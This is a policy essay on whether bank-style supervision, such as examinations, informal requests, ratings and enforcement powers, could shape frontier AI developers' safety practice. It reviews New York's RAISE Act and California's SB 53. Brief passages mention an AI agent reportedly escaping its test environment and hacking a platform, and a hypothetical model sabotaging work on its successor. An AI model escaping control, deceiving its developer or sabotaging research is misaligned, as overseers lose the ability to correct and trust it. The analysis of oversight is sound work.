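# Informal Supervisory Expectations as a Way to Shape the Safety Practice of AI Developers

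## What a supervisory expectation is and why banks follow one

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of particular banks by public officials who can see inside information and use judgment about what to ask for. In the United States, these officials change what banks do largely through letters, meetings, confidential grades and published advice, most of which is not legally binding. A public authority might be able to steer the safety practice of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the same way without first making formal rules. That depends, to begin with, on why the method works on banks.

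American banks answer to three federal agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. All three employ examiners, who inspect a bank's records, systems and management and report on them. *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024), a speech by the then acting head of the OCC, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving; a driver can obey the speed limit and still endanger others.

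Both rules and supervision are particularly useful in banking because nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, whereas an environmental agency can measure what a factory emits. Bank rules therefore set requirements for things that can be measured, such as the capital a bank holds to absorb losses, and a bank can meet those requirements while taking risks that defeat their purpose. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that finding such risks is the proper job of supervision today.

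### Rule, guidance and request

An authority can tell a bank what it wants in three ways, and the history of bank capital has an example of each. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors.

A rule is a legally binding requirement. A US agency usually makes one by publishing a proposal and responding to public comments, under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 1985, US banking agencies began to adopt binding minimums for capital. A bank that falls below the minimum breaks the law, whether or not its examiners consider it prudent.

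Guidance is a published statement of what an authority considers good practice, and it is not binding by itself. Minimum capital ratios were guidance of this kind until the 1980s. Tarullo describes them as rudimentary guidelines that drew supervisors' attention when a bank breached them. Falling below the ratio did not itself break the law, and supervisors had to decide whether the shortfall called for action.

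An examiner's request goes to one firm. In the same years, a supervisor could conclude that a bank which met the published ratio still ran too much risk because of what it had lent and to whom. The supervisor could then tell that bank's managers alone to hold more capital or lend differently.

A supervisory expectation is something an authority's staff want a firm to do, though no rule requires it. Staff may state it in guidance, a letter or a meeting. The term covers both the old capital guideline and an informal request to a single bank.

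Guidance can carry more legal weight than the definition suggests if a statute gives it that weight. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress told the bank agencies to set standards for matters such as internal controls, loan documentation and pay, and let them choose between regulations and guidelines. If a bank misses a standard in a regulation, the agency must demand a plan to fix the problem. The agency may also demand a plan when the standard is in a guideline, so a bank cannot safely treat the guideline as mere advice, even though it is still only guidance.

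People inside and outside the agencies disagree about how far supervision extends beyond checking that banks obey rules. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) compares two of the Federal Reserve's own definitions. In the 2016 version, supervisors monitor, inspect and examine banks to see that they comply with the rules and operate in a safe and sound manner. The 1954 version is much longer and gives supervisors a more active role, which includes giving "counsel and advice" on operating problems and requiring managers to correct unsound conditions. Conti-Brown and Vanatta think the older version describes the work better, since officials have always pressed for things that no rule contained. The capital example supports them, because the agencies supervised capital for decades without a rule on it.

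### How an examination runs

Most expectations aimed at a single firm come out of an examination, which is a structured inspection of one bank. For example, a bank may still run operating systems whose maker no longer issues security fixes. The OCC and the FDIC, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, mention this as a weakness that attackers commonly exploit and that other controls may not easily compensate for.

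Most banks have a full examination about once a year, but smaller banks in good condition can wait 18 months. Regulators estimated that a change in the law could let as many as 188 more community banks use the longer interval (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

The process starts before the review, when the examiner in charge sends the bank a list of what the team wants to see, such as loan files, board minutes, internal audit reports and, in this case, an inventory of computer systems. Although much of what follows in an examination is informal, the bank has little choice about this request, because Congress gave the agencies a legal right to inspect. That right descends from the English crown's right to "visit" the corporations it had chartered and check that they kept to their charters.

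Examiners then review the material, at the bank's offices or remotely. They sample loans, question staff and compare written policy with what people do. Each of the larger banks has a dedicated team that monitors it year-round. Specialist teams, which gained standing inside the agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, examine the same issue at several banks at once, which is called a horizontal review. In the example, a specialist might notice that the bank's inventory leaves out the old machines, or that managers have put off replacing them three years in a row.

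At the exit meeting, the examiners tell managers what they found. Managers can correct a factual mistake, argue that the problem is small, or promise to fix it. Much depends on how the examiners handle the conversation, and the OCC prepares them for it. Its staff can spend more than five years qualifying as commissioned examiners, according to Hsu, and the tests include simulated meetings in which agency leaders play the bankers and directors. The examiners in charge at large banks have worked at the agency for an average of 29 years.

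The board of directors then receives a written report. If the examiners are worried enough about the old systems, the bank also receives a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written notice that it should correct a stated problem. The agencies say a bank "must take corrective action" on an MRA. But under the Federal Register rule, in force since 2 November 2026, failure to correct the problem is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the statutory ground on which the agencies can punish imprudence.

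The examiners also give the bank a confidential supervisory rating, which affects its costs and what it is permitted to do. The usual system is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (the best) to 5.

If the bank does nothing, the agency may seek a written commitment from the board before turning to its formal powers under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. It can order the bank to cease and desist from an unsafe or unsound practice, and can issue a temporary order at once if waiting for the proceedings to finish would put the bank or its depositors at risk. It can also fine a bank or an individual up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for reckless conduct that forms part of a pattern, causes more than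 a minimal loss or brings the offender a gain. The maximum is considerably higher for knowing conduct that causes a substantial loss. The FDIC can also end the bank's deposit insurance.

Almost nobody outside the bank and the agency will hear of the matter until it reaches a formal order. Examination findings, ratings and related letters are confidential supervisory information, which neither the bank nor the agency may normally publish. Conti-Brown and Vanatta note that people who leak it can go to jail.

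### Why banks comply

Tarullo writes that most of what supervisors tell banks has no legal force, but that it is meant to change what banks do and "usually, though not always, does". He helped run the system he describes, and outsiders cannot check his claim by counting the requests that banks ignore, because those requests are confidential. But complaints from critics of the system also suggest that banks tend to comply. When the OCC and the FDIC asked for comments on their 2026 rule, one supporter of the rule complained that bank employees spend more and more of their time complying with examiners' mandates. Another complained that MRAs had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private dealings with each institution. Neither complaint would make sense if banks felt free to ignore what examiners tell them.

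Banks comply partly for reasons that have little to do with force. An examiner who has seen many banks may simply be right about the old computers, and a small bank may be glad of the advice. The agency will also be back next year, or already has staff assigned to the bank, and a manager who refuses a modest request today will need the same people's goodwill over something larger. Confidentiality helps too, because a bank can concede a point and fix the problem without its depositors or competitors finding out, whereas the agencies normally publish formal orders.

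Without authority, a supervisor is only an adviser, however long its memory. Hsu likens supervision to diplomacy, in which officials try to correct behavior deftly and have the authority to escalate when necessary. For about a century, federal bank supervisors could try to persuade banks but had very little usable authority, and their record in that period is the best evidence of how much authority matters.

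### From closing a bank to grading it, 1863 to 1978

Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 1863 to charter national banks, which issued notes that circulated as money and had to back them with government bonds lodged with the Treasury. The Comptroller could send examiners into a bank, and could place one that broke the statute in receivership, where an official would wind it up. The Comptroller had almost no legal powers between inspection and closure. Closing a bank over a modest breach would deprive its customers of credit, so Comptrollers often let breaches pass. If a bank was imprudent but had not broken the statute, the OCC could demand a change but had no legal means to force one.

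*Private Finance, Public Power*, a history of American bank supervision (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025), describes how officials built a surprising amount on this base. *Bank Supervision and the Lost Century of Federal Administrative Law*, Parrillo's essay on the book, shows how far the early OCC stretched its mandate. The statute required it to charter any applicant who met certain objective criteria, but the first Comptroller, Hugh McCulloch, also weighed applicants' character and business prospects. The statute provided for examiners by the day as needed, and the OCC turned them into a permanent corps that checked banks' general soundness as well as breaches of law. McCulloch conceded in 1864 that he might seem to have gone beyond the act, but said he had kept to its spirit.

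The examiners' reports from those years cover the competence of the cashier, the condition of the loans and the quality of the safe. Conti-Brown and Vanatta write that when examiners found problems, "short of closing a bank, they could only guide, nudge, and cajole". The OCC was assertive at first, but its authority depended on its officials' reputation and weakened when its political standing fell in the early 1870s. A New York financial paper insisted that no law had ever created the office of bank examiner, and the OCC settled into a more deferential style that lasted until the twentieth century.

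The agencies that came later also had drastic penalties. The Federal Reserve, founded in 1913, could refuse to lend to a bank. The FDIC, created in the 1930s, could withdraw deposit insurance, which would soon put most banks out of business. Examiners kept making requests anyway. In 1951, the OCC's instructions to its staff already called the comments on "Matters Requiring Attention" one of the most important parts of the examination report, fifteen years before Congress gave regulators any general power to issue orders. Written requests are therefore older than the graded penalties that now back them. They always had some threat behind them, but the early threats were so drastic that a banker could reasonably doubt whether anyone would carry them out.

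Congress filled the gap in two steps. In October 1966 it passed the *Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966*, which let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices and remove bank officials in certain cases. The act did not define "unsafe or unsound," but John Horne, who chaired the board that oversaw savings and loan associations, told Congress that it meant conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" which could bring abnormal risk or loss if it continued. Some courts have since relied on his wording. An agency could now act against imprudent conduct without first finding that an institution had broken a specific rule, and without closing the institution.

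Orders, however, were aimed at future conduct. In the mid-1970s, a bank under financial pressure could break the limits on dealings with its affiliates knowing that, in some cases, the worst it faced was an instruction to reverse the deal and not repeat it. In 1978 Congress added civil fines and widened the power to remove officials. The same legislation required uniform examination standards and set up the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the agencies, which produced the common rating system the following year. *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes such enforcement actions as a key supervisory tool from the mid-1960s on.

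### What a poor rating costs

Supervisors reserve fines and orders for banks that refuse to change, but they rate every bank at every examination. Over time, Congress and the agencies have attached many consequences to those ratings.

A bank with a low rating pays higher premiums for its deposit insurance. It may need approval to change its directors or senior managers, and its examiners will at least expect a plan to improve whatever they marked down. Which businesses a banking group may enter also depends on its ratings. In 1999 Congress let commercial banks share an owner with investment banks, but only if every insured bank in the group was "well managed", which it defined as an overall rating of 1 or 2. After the 2008 crisis, Congress extended the condition to the holding company.

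The agencies also have leverage over banks because mergers need their approval. The statute lets an agency refuse a merger because of doubts about "managerial resources" or the effect on financial stability, and a poor grade for management is plainly relevant to the first. Delay can hurt almost as much as refusal, since many deals depend on timing. Tarullo observes that banks may attend to supervisors' concerns considerably more diligently around a merger application than at other times. This leverage works only on banks that want to buy or sell something.

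The rating system also connects these consequences to even the most minor request. A May FFIEC notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists a bank's "responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisory authorities" among the factors in the management grade. Under the system, examiners give that grade "special consideration" when they set the overall one, and the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. A bank that ignores its examiners' advice about old computers can therefore get a lower management grade, then a lower overall grade, and lose some of its freedom to expand, even if no rule about computers is involved.

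That connection may soon weaken. The May notice proposed to delete the responsiveness factor and the special consideration, and to reserve a management grade of 3 or worse mainly for weaknesses that create material financial risk. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision that ties ratings more closely to material risks, and recommended that its member agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will apply the existing system until the OCC adopts the revision, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). If the proposed deletions take effect, a bank will be able to ignore a minor request with less risk to its rating, although the request's wording and legal status will not have changed.

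An examiner's request is informal, but the consequences of refusing it come from acts of Congress and what agencies build on them: the right to inspect, deposit insurance that a bank cannot easily do without, the "well managed" test, merger approval, and cease-and-desist orders. An AI authority that copied only the letters and meetings would start with less power than the Comptroller had in 1863, when he could at least demand to see a bank's books and, as a last resort, close it.

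## Judging whether AI development suits this kind of oversight

A legislature could give an AI authority the powers that bank examiners have, but this would help only if AI development resembles banking in the ways that make examiners useful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside safety evaluators inside frontier AI companies and cited banking as a precedent, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank supervision and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, replied that examiners can make a bank drop a line of business, limit its growth or, at the extreme, close. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, though a legislature could meet her objection by giving them the examiners' powers.

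### The argument for supervising developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's summary of his longer 2025 paper, argues that AI development suits this kind of oversight. It defines supervision by two powers, access to inside information and discretion. Without opening a formal investigation, supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings, question staff at any level and ask for more data. They can then respond in ways that range from giving informal advice to requiring a change of practice or delaying a product launch. Each power makes the other more useful, because discretion lets officials act on dangers that fixed rules missed, and inside information means they don't have to guess when they use that discretion.

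Wills argues that the combination works best where firms know more than the government and the facts keep changing. Officials learn the business by watching it, and can act on what they learn before anyone has written a rule. Firms have reason to be candid because those that cooperate can expect lighter treatment. Besides banking, he points to aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as fields where governments already supervise firms with more expertise than their own.

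He thinks AI development fits this description. Detailed rules for it would soon be out of date. The most serious risks are still speculative, so strict limits now might give up real benefits to prevent harms that never occur. But a government that did nothing would have no warning if those harms did occur. Supervisors could watch, learn and keep their stronger powers in reserve. They would also learn what advances a developer had not announced and how it was using AI tools in its own work.

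His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Among those risks, supervisors may act arbitrarily, defer to companies that pay far better than the government, obstruct useful products, widen their remit over time, or attract hackers who want the companies' secrets. Wills believes that careful design and hiring can contain these problems.

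However, Wills's design would back informal pressure with a statute. The statute would forbid developers to do certain things, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin gently, by collecting regular reports and passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Without the ban, developers might still share good practices voluntarily, but supervisors would probably lose access to the most awkward documents and would certainly lose the power to delay a release.

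Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers could opt in to certification instead of facing a ban. Private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify them, and in return they would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This is closer to the position of a bank, which accepts examiners along with its charter and deposit insurance. Under either scheme, the developer has a legal reason to accept oversight.

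Supervision can be as light as an occasional visit. A permanent team for each firm costs much more, and it is rare outside nuclear power and high finance. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. The two industries share some features that could justify the expense:

- Firms can learn to pass a predictable inspection without becoming safer, so inspectors need to be able to ask unexpected questions.
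- A large bank or a nuclear plant is so complicated that an outsider takes a long time to understand it.
- Conditions can deteriorate between scheduled visits.
- An accident can cost society far more than the inspectors do.
- There are few enough firms for the government to afford a team at each.

Frontier AI seems to have most of these features. The number of firms is the easiest to check. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would deliberately cover only a handful of well-funded developers, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise recommends that statutes apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. But a small number of firms can be a result of regulation as well as a reason for it. Hill warns that continuous supervision is expensive for the firms too, which may entrench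 the large ones and keep out smaller competitors. Banks and nuclear plants may have permanent inspectors mainly because bank runs and meltdowns frighten voters, in which case the shared features explain less than they appear to.

### What bank examiners add to the rules

Modern bank examiners work alongside rules that fill half a dozen volumes of the federal code. Tarullo's theory of what examiners should add to those rules provides a stricter test of the comparison with AI.

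When a bank fails, the damage can spread to other banks and to sound businesses that lose access to credit. Insured depositors have little reason to monitor their bank. But a bank that took no risk could hold only Treasury securities and would make no loans. Policymakers therefore have to decide how much risk of failure to accept in exchange for more lending. Because nobody can measure that risk directly, they express the choice through substitutes such as capital rules.

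Under these rules, regulators give each type of asset a risk weight based mainly on the past performance of similar assets. A bank must hold more capital against assets with higher weights. Banks can then look for assets that are riskier than their weights suggest.

Tarullo's classic example is the credit line, a promise to lend a customer up to a set amount on request. Under the first international capital rules, a line of up to one year had a weight of zero and a longer line 50%. The standard minimum for capital was 8% of weighted assets. A bank that promised a company $100 million for 13 months would therefore need $4 million in capital ($100 million × 0.5 × 0.08), but it would need none if it promised the same amount for 364 days.

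Predictably, a large share of credit lines came to last just under a year. Customers are more likely to draw on a line that stays open longer, and regulators had presumably chosen the zero weight with a mix of shorter and longer lines in mind. The banks still met their capital ratios, but the same ratio now covered more risk.

The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer formally "uncommitted" lines while quietly assuring customers that they will honor them. Banks do not formally report such lines, so regulators need somebody inside the bank to find them.

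Tarullo considers such discoveries central to an examiner's job, along with finding that a bank never properly checked whether its borrowers could repay or that its risk model is wrong. The theory also limits what examiners should ask for. Where policymakers have already chosen a level of safety, Tarullo wants supervisors to protect that choice rather than push banks to become ever safer.

If no rule covers a subject, though, supervisors have to choose the level themselves. They did this routinely in the 1960s, when there were few such rules. Tarullo writes that the agencies probably did no economic analysis of how much capital banks ought to hold. The country's balance between lending and safety was the sum of many decisions supervisors made about particular practices.

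### AI developers beside banks

AI developers are at least as opaque as banks. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, so it had to take less on trust than other readers did.

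A developer's most capable model may not be available to the public. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. Oversight that began only at release would not cover this model.

The premise about speed also holds. A bank can take on new risks quickly because its main input is money, which is easy to move from one kind of lending to another. A developer can move computing power between projects in a similar way, and AI capabilities have been improving faster. The research group Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described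 the situation as of July 15, a delay that thezvi says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. An annual examination, which is what most banks get, would often concern models that the developer had already replaced.

The comparison with banks is weaker on what firms know about their own risks. A bank's managers can normally find out what they have lent and to whom. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that abilities can emerge during training that nobody intended or predicted, so a developer may not know what its model can do. According to 凤凰网科技, Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, whose team tests unreleased models for major developers, told CNBC that outside testing can show whether a model can perform a dangerous task. Judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, tools, permissions, security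 controls and logs. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester tried. An examiner with complete access would know what the developer knows, but might still not know enough to judge the risks.

There is also no agreed measure of AI safety comparable to the capital ratio. Even capability is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has units that, like degrees Celsius, always represent the same amount of change. Benchmark scores measure something related to capability but not identical to it. Safety is harder still to measure, since it also depends on a developer's safeguards and on what people do with the model. Regulators could derive risk weights for loans from a long record of losses, but no such record exists for catastrophic AI failures.

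The closest existing substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and ARI's blueprint uses 10²⁶. Schuett and colleagues warn that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, so they treat such thresholds as a first filter. Developers could train models just below the threshold, as banks wrote credit lines for just under a year. An authority can also use a threshold only to choose which developers to examine, not to decide how safe a model should be.

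Few other rules would settle that question. The AI Act requires developers of the models it covers to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but a duty to mitigate risk does not determine how much risk may remain.

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model to help build its successor, but tests for whether the model would sabotage the work are inconclusive. An examiner asks the developer to wait two months for better tests. A bank examiner worried about 364-day credit lines could appeal to the level of safety the capital rules were meant to secure, but the AI examiner would have to rely on personal judgment to weigh two months of progress against an uncertain danger. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds a requirement to evaluate such internal models practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria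 and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but supporters of supervision also need to answer these questions.

Examiners who have to decide for themselves how strict to be are also easier to push toward leniency. Tarullo observes that in ordinary times almost nobody campaigns for banks to lend less. When the banking agencies proposed guidance on commercial real estate lending in January 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. In AI, some people do campaign for strictness, including some who want to pause AI self-improvement or prohibit superintelligence. But they would not be present when an examiner was deciding in private whether to press one developer for a two-month delay.

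### Flexible methods and public principles

Supporters of supervision can reply that the lack of a metric is a reason to prefer supervision. If nobody knows how to measure safety, a detailed rule will probably require the wrong thing, whereas an examiner can change a request when the evidence changes. Schuett and colleagues agree that a specific rule can easily be ineffective or needlessly burdensome when people understand the risk poorly. They add that firms may follow the letter of such a rule and exploit its gaps, and cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example.

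The reply is persuasive about methods, but it does not show that examiners should decide how much danger the public must bear. A legislature can address that question openly, in general terms, and still leave the methods to developers and examiners. Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which the law would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor each developer's compliance, with powers to demand information and perhaps staff permanently in its offices. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and the principles would probably give way to more specific rules as good practices emerged.

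Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this plan so that readers can dispute them. The most important for supervision is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed instructions. That is plausible, since a competent reader can find a flaw in a safety case without being able to design the safeguards. They also assume that developers are best able to invent safety measures but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They concede that this conflict could support either principles or rules, because a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. They would favor more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if academics or others could improve on them as well as developers could, and if legal certainty were a central aim.

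Regulation of other industries has moved both toward and away from detailed rules. US nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements from government experts, who at first knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward principles because the old requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Bank regulation went from decades of supervisory judgment to binding capital ratios. AI looks more like banking in that most of the expertise is in the companies.

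Principles do not remove the examiner's difficulty, however, because "acceptable" risk is hardly more precise than an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A public principle would give an examiner's request a better foundation, but someone would still have to decide what it meant for a particular model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should choose rules and also build the institutions that generate them, such as registration systems for frontier models.

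It matters who runs those institutions. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is the private body that oversees US stockbrokers. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

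An AI authority could make some requests before anyone settles these questions. Schuett and colleagues think governments can already specify what categories of information developers should report, and an examiner could informally ask for the same information in a common format. Neither that request nor asking a developer to run a test its competitors already use would involve much of a trade-off between safety and progress. Asking a developer to hold back a model would involve a large one, and without a publicly chosen standard, the examiner would be making that choice for the public in a private meeting.

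## What AI authorities can put behind a request today

When an official asks a developer to hold back a model, the developer's response will depend partly on what it would lose by refusing. A bank that refuses its examiners risks a worse rating, a blocked merger and eventually a formal order. No AI authority can impose all of these penalties, and some can impose none.

Two requests are useful for comparing the authorities. In the first, which is modest, an official asks a developer to send the results of its safety tests in a common format. The second is for the two-month delay in using a new model to help build its successor. An authority's chance of getting either depends on its powers to demand information, issue orders and impose fines, and on what it can achieve through letters, meetings or guidance.

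### New York

New York has come closest to placing AI developers under a bank supervisor. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

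The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill S. 8828, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways a model could contribute to such harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

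Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

The developer writes all of these documents itself. The act gives the office no express right to read internal files, question staff or test a model. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the act does not expressly entitle the office to see it. Each large developer must name a contact person responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, which is a smaller duty than answering them. DFS has broad powers to examine banks, but the RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law and does not extend those powers to AI developers.

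The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under New York's definition, the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A developer might not have to report an escape like that under New York's definition.

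#### Who can penalize a developer

Under the statute, the state's attorney general enforces the act, though published summaries differ on this. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't.

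The office's own power to fine is much smaller. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts. The office can also recover a developer's unpaid share of the office's costs.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the duty to register with fines of up to $1 million. The law firm Davis Polk describes a $1,000 daily penalty and says DFS enforces it. Wiley thinks the attorney general can also act over a missing disclosure statement. The wording allows that reading, because the attorney general can sue over any document that a developer must "transmit", and the daily penalty is in addition to any others.

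This division gives the office less leverage over developers. A federal bank agency can bring its own case against a bank that ignores its examiners. If a developer ignores the New York office, the office can pass incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, an elected official with other priorities. She can seek a penalty only if the developer has broken one of the listed duties. She can subpoena documents under her general powers to investigate illegality, but she would have to open a formal investigation, which supervision is supposed to make unnecessary in most cases.

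#### What the office can get without an order

The act gives the office no power to order a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That was the bill's closest equivalent to the ban on unsafe or unsound banking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced it with text closer to California's law, so an official who wants a developer to hold back a release has no general prohibition to cite.

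The official can still point to the developer's own framework. Suppose the office informally persuades a developer to add a promise that no model will help build its successor until tests for sabotage are conclusive. The developer was free to decline the request, but once the promise is in the published framework, breaking it can cost the developer $1 million. The developer can delete the promise later but must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

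This is probably the office's best route to a real change in safety practice, but it gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep specific promises out of the framework, because a vague framework is harder to violate. The act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles a list of subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. The office could tell a developer that its description is not detailed enough to comply, and the attorney general could sue if they agreed, but neither could dictate what the thresholds should be.

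The office has a stronger position when it asks for the test results, because it can make rules. The act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, so it could tell a reluctant developer to expect a rule requiring the results if the developer doesn't send them voluntarily. Davis Polk notes that such rules must go through public notice and comment, which takes time. It is less clear that a rule could require a two-month delay, since the act's examples of additional requirements all concern information.

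A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a license, but the act sets no test of safety that a developer could fail. Wills proposed requiring developers to accept supervision before training such models, whereas New York only requires them to file a form and pay their share of the costs. The first Comptroller of the Currency added a test of character for bank charters, but an official who added a safety test today would face much better lawyers than he did.

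#### Steps taken so far

The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is very new. Its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations, for which she was still hiring.

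New York is also building expertise outside DIGIT. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a state research center backed by $55 million, Chip Dispatch reports. Its researchers will study questions such as whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. DIGIT could draw on their findings when it questions a developer, but the center's work does not give DIGIT access to unreleased models.

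These steps are mostly administrative, and DIGIT has yet to show how it will use letters and meetings. Its parent department, New York's financial regulator DFS, uses guidance routinely. In September 2026 DFS urged banks and insurers to consider whether to update their cybersecurity risk assessments in response to the launch of powerful new AI models, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A former head of DFS was the defendant in *NRA v. Vullo*, a Supreme Court case about informal pressure on insurers.

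### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. New York took most of its definitions and duties from this law, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the requirement that large developers publish a framework and follow it. According to Davis Polk's comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, requires no disclosure statement, and caps fines at $1 million for each violation, first or repeat. California's attorney general enforces the law.

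The larger difference is that California has no counterpart to DIGIT. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 does not give that office New York's broad authority to write further reporting rules. The law therefore sets penalties for violating a fixed list of duties, but it does not assign officials to follow particular developers and ask them for more than those duties require.

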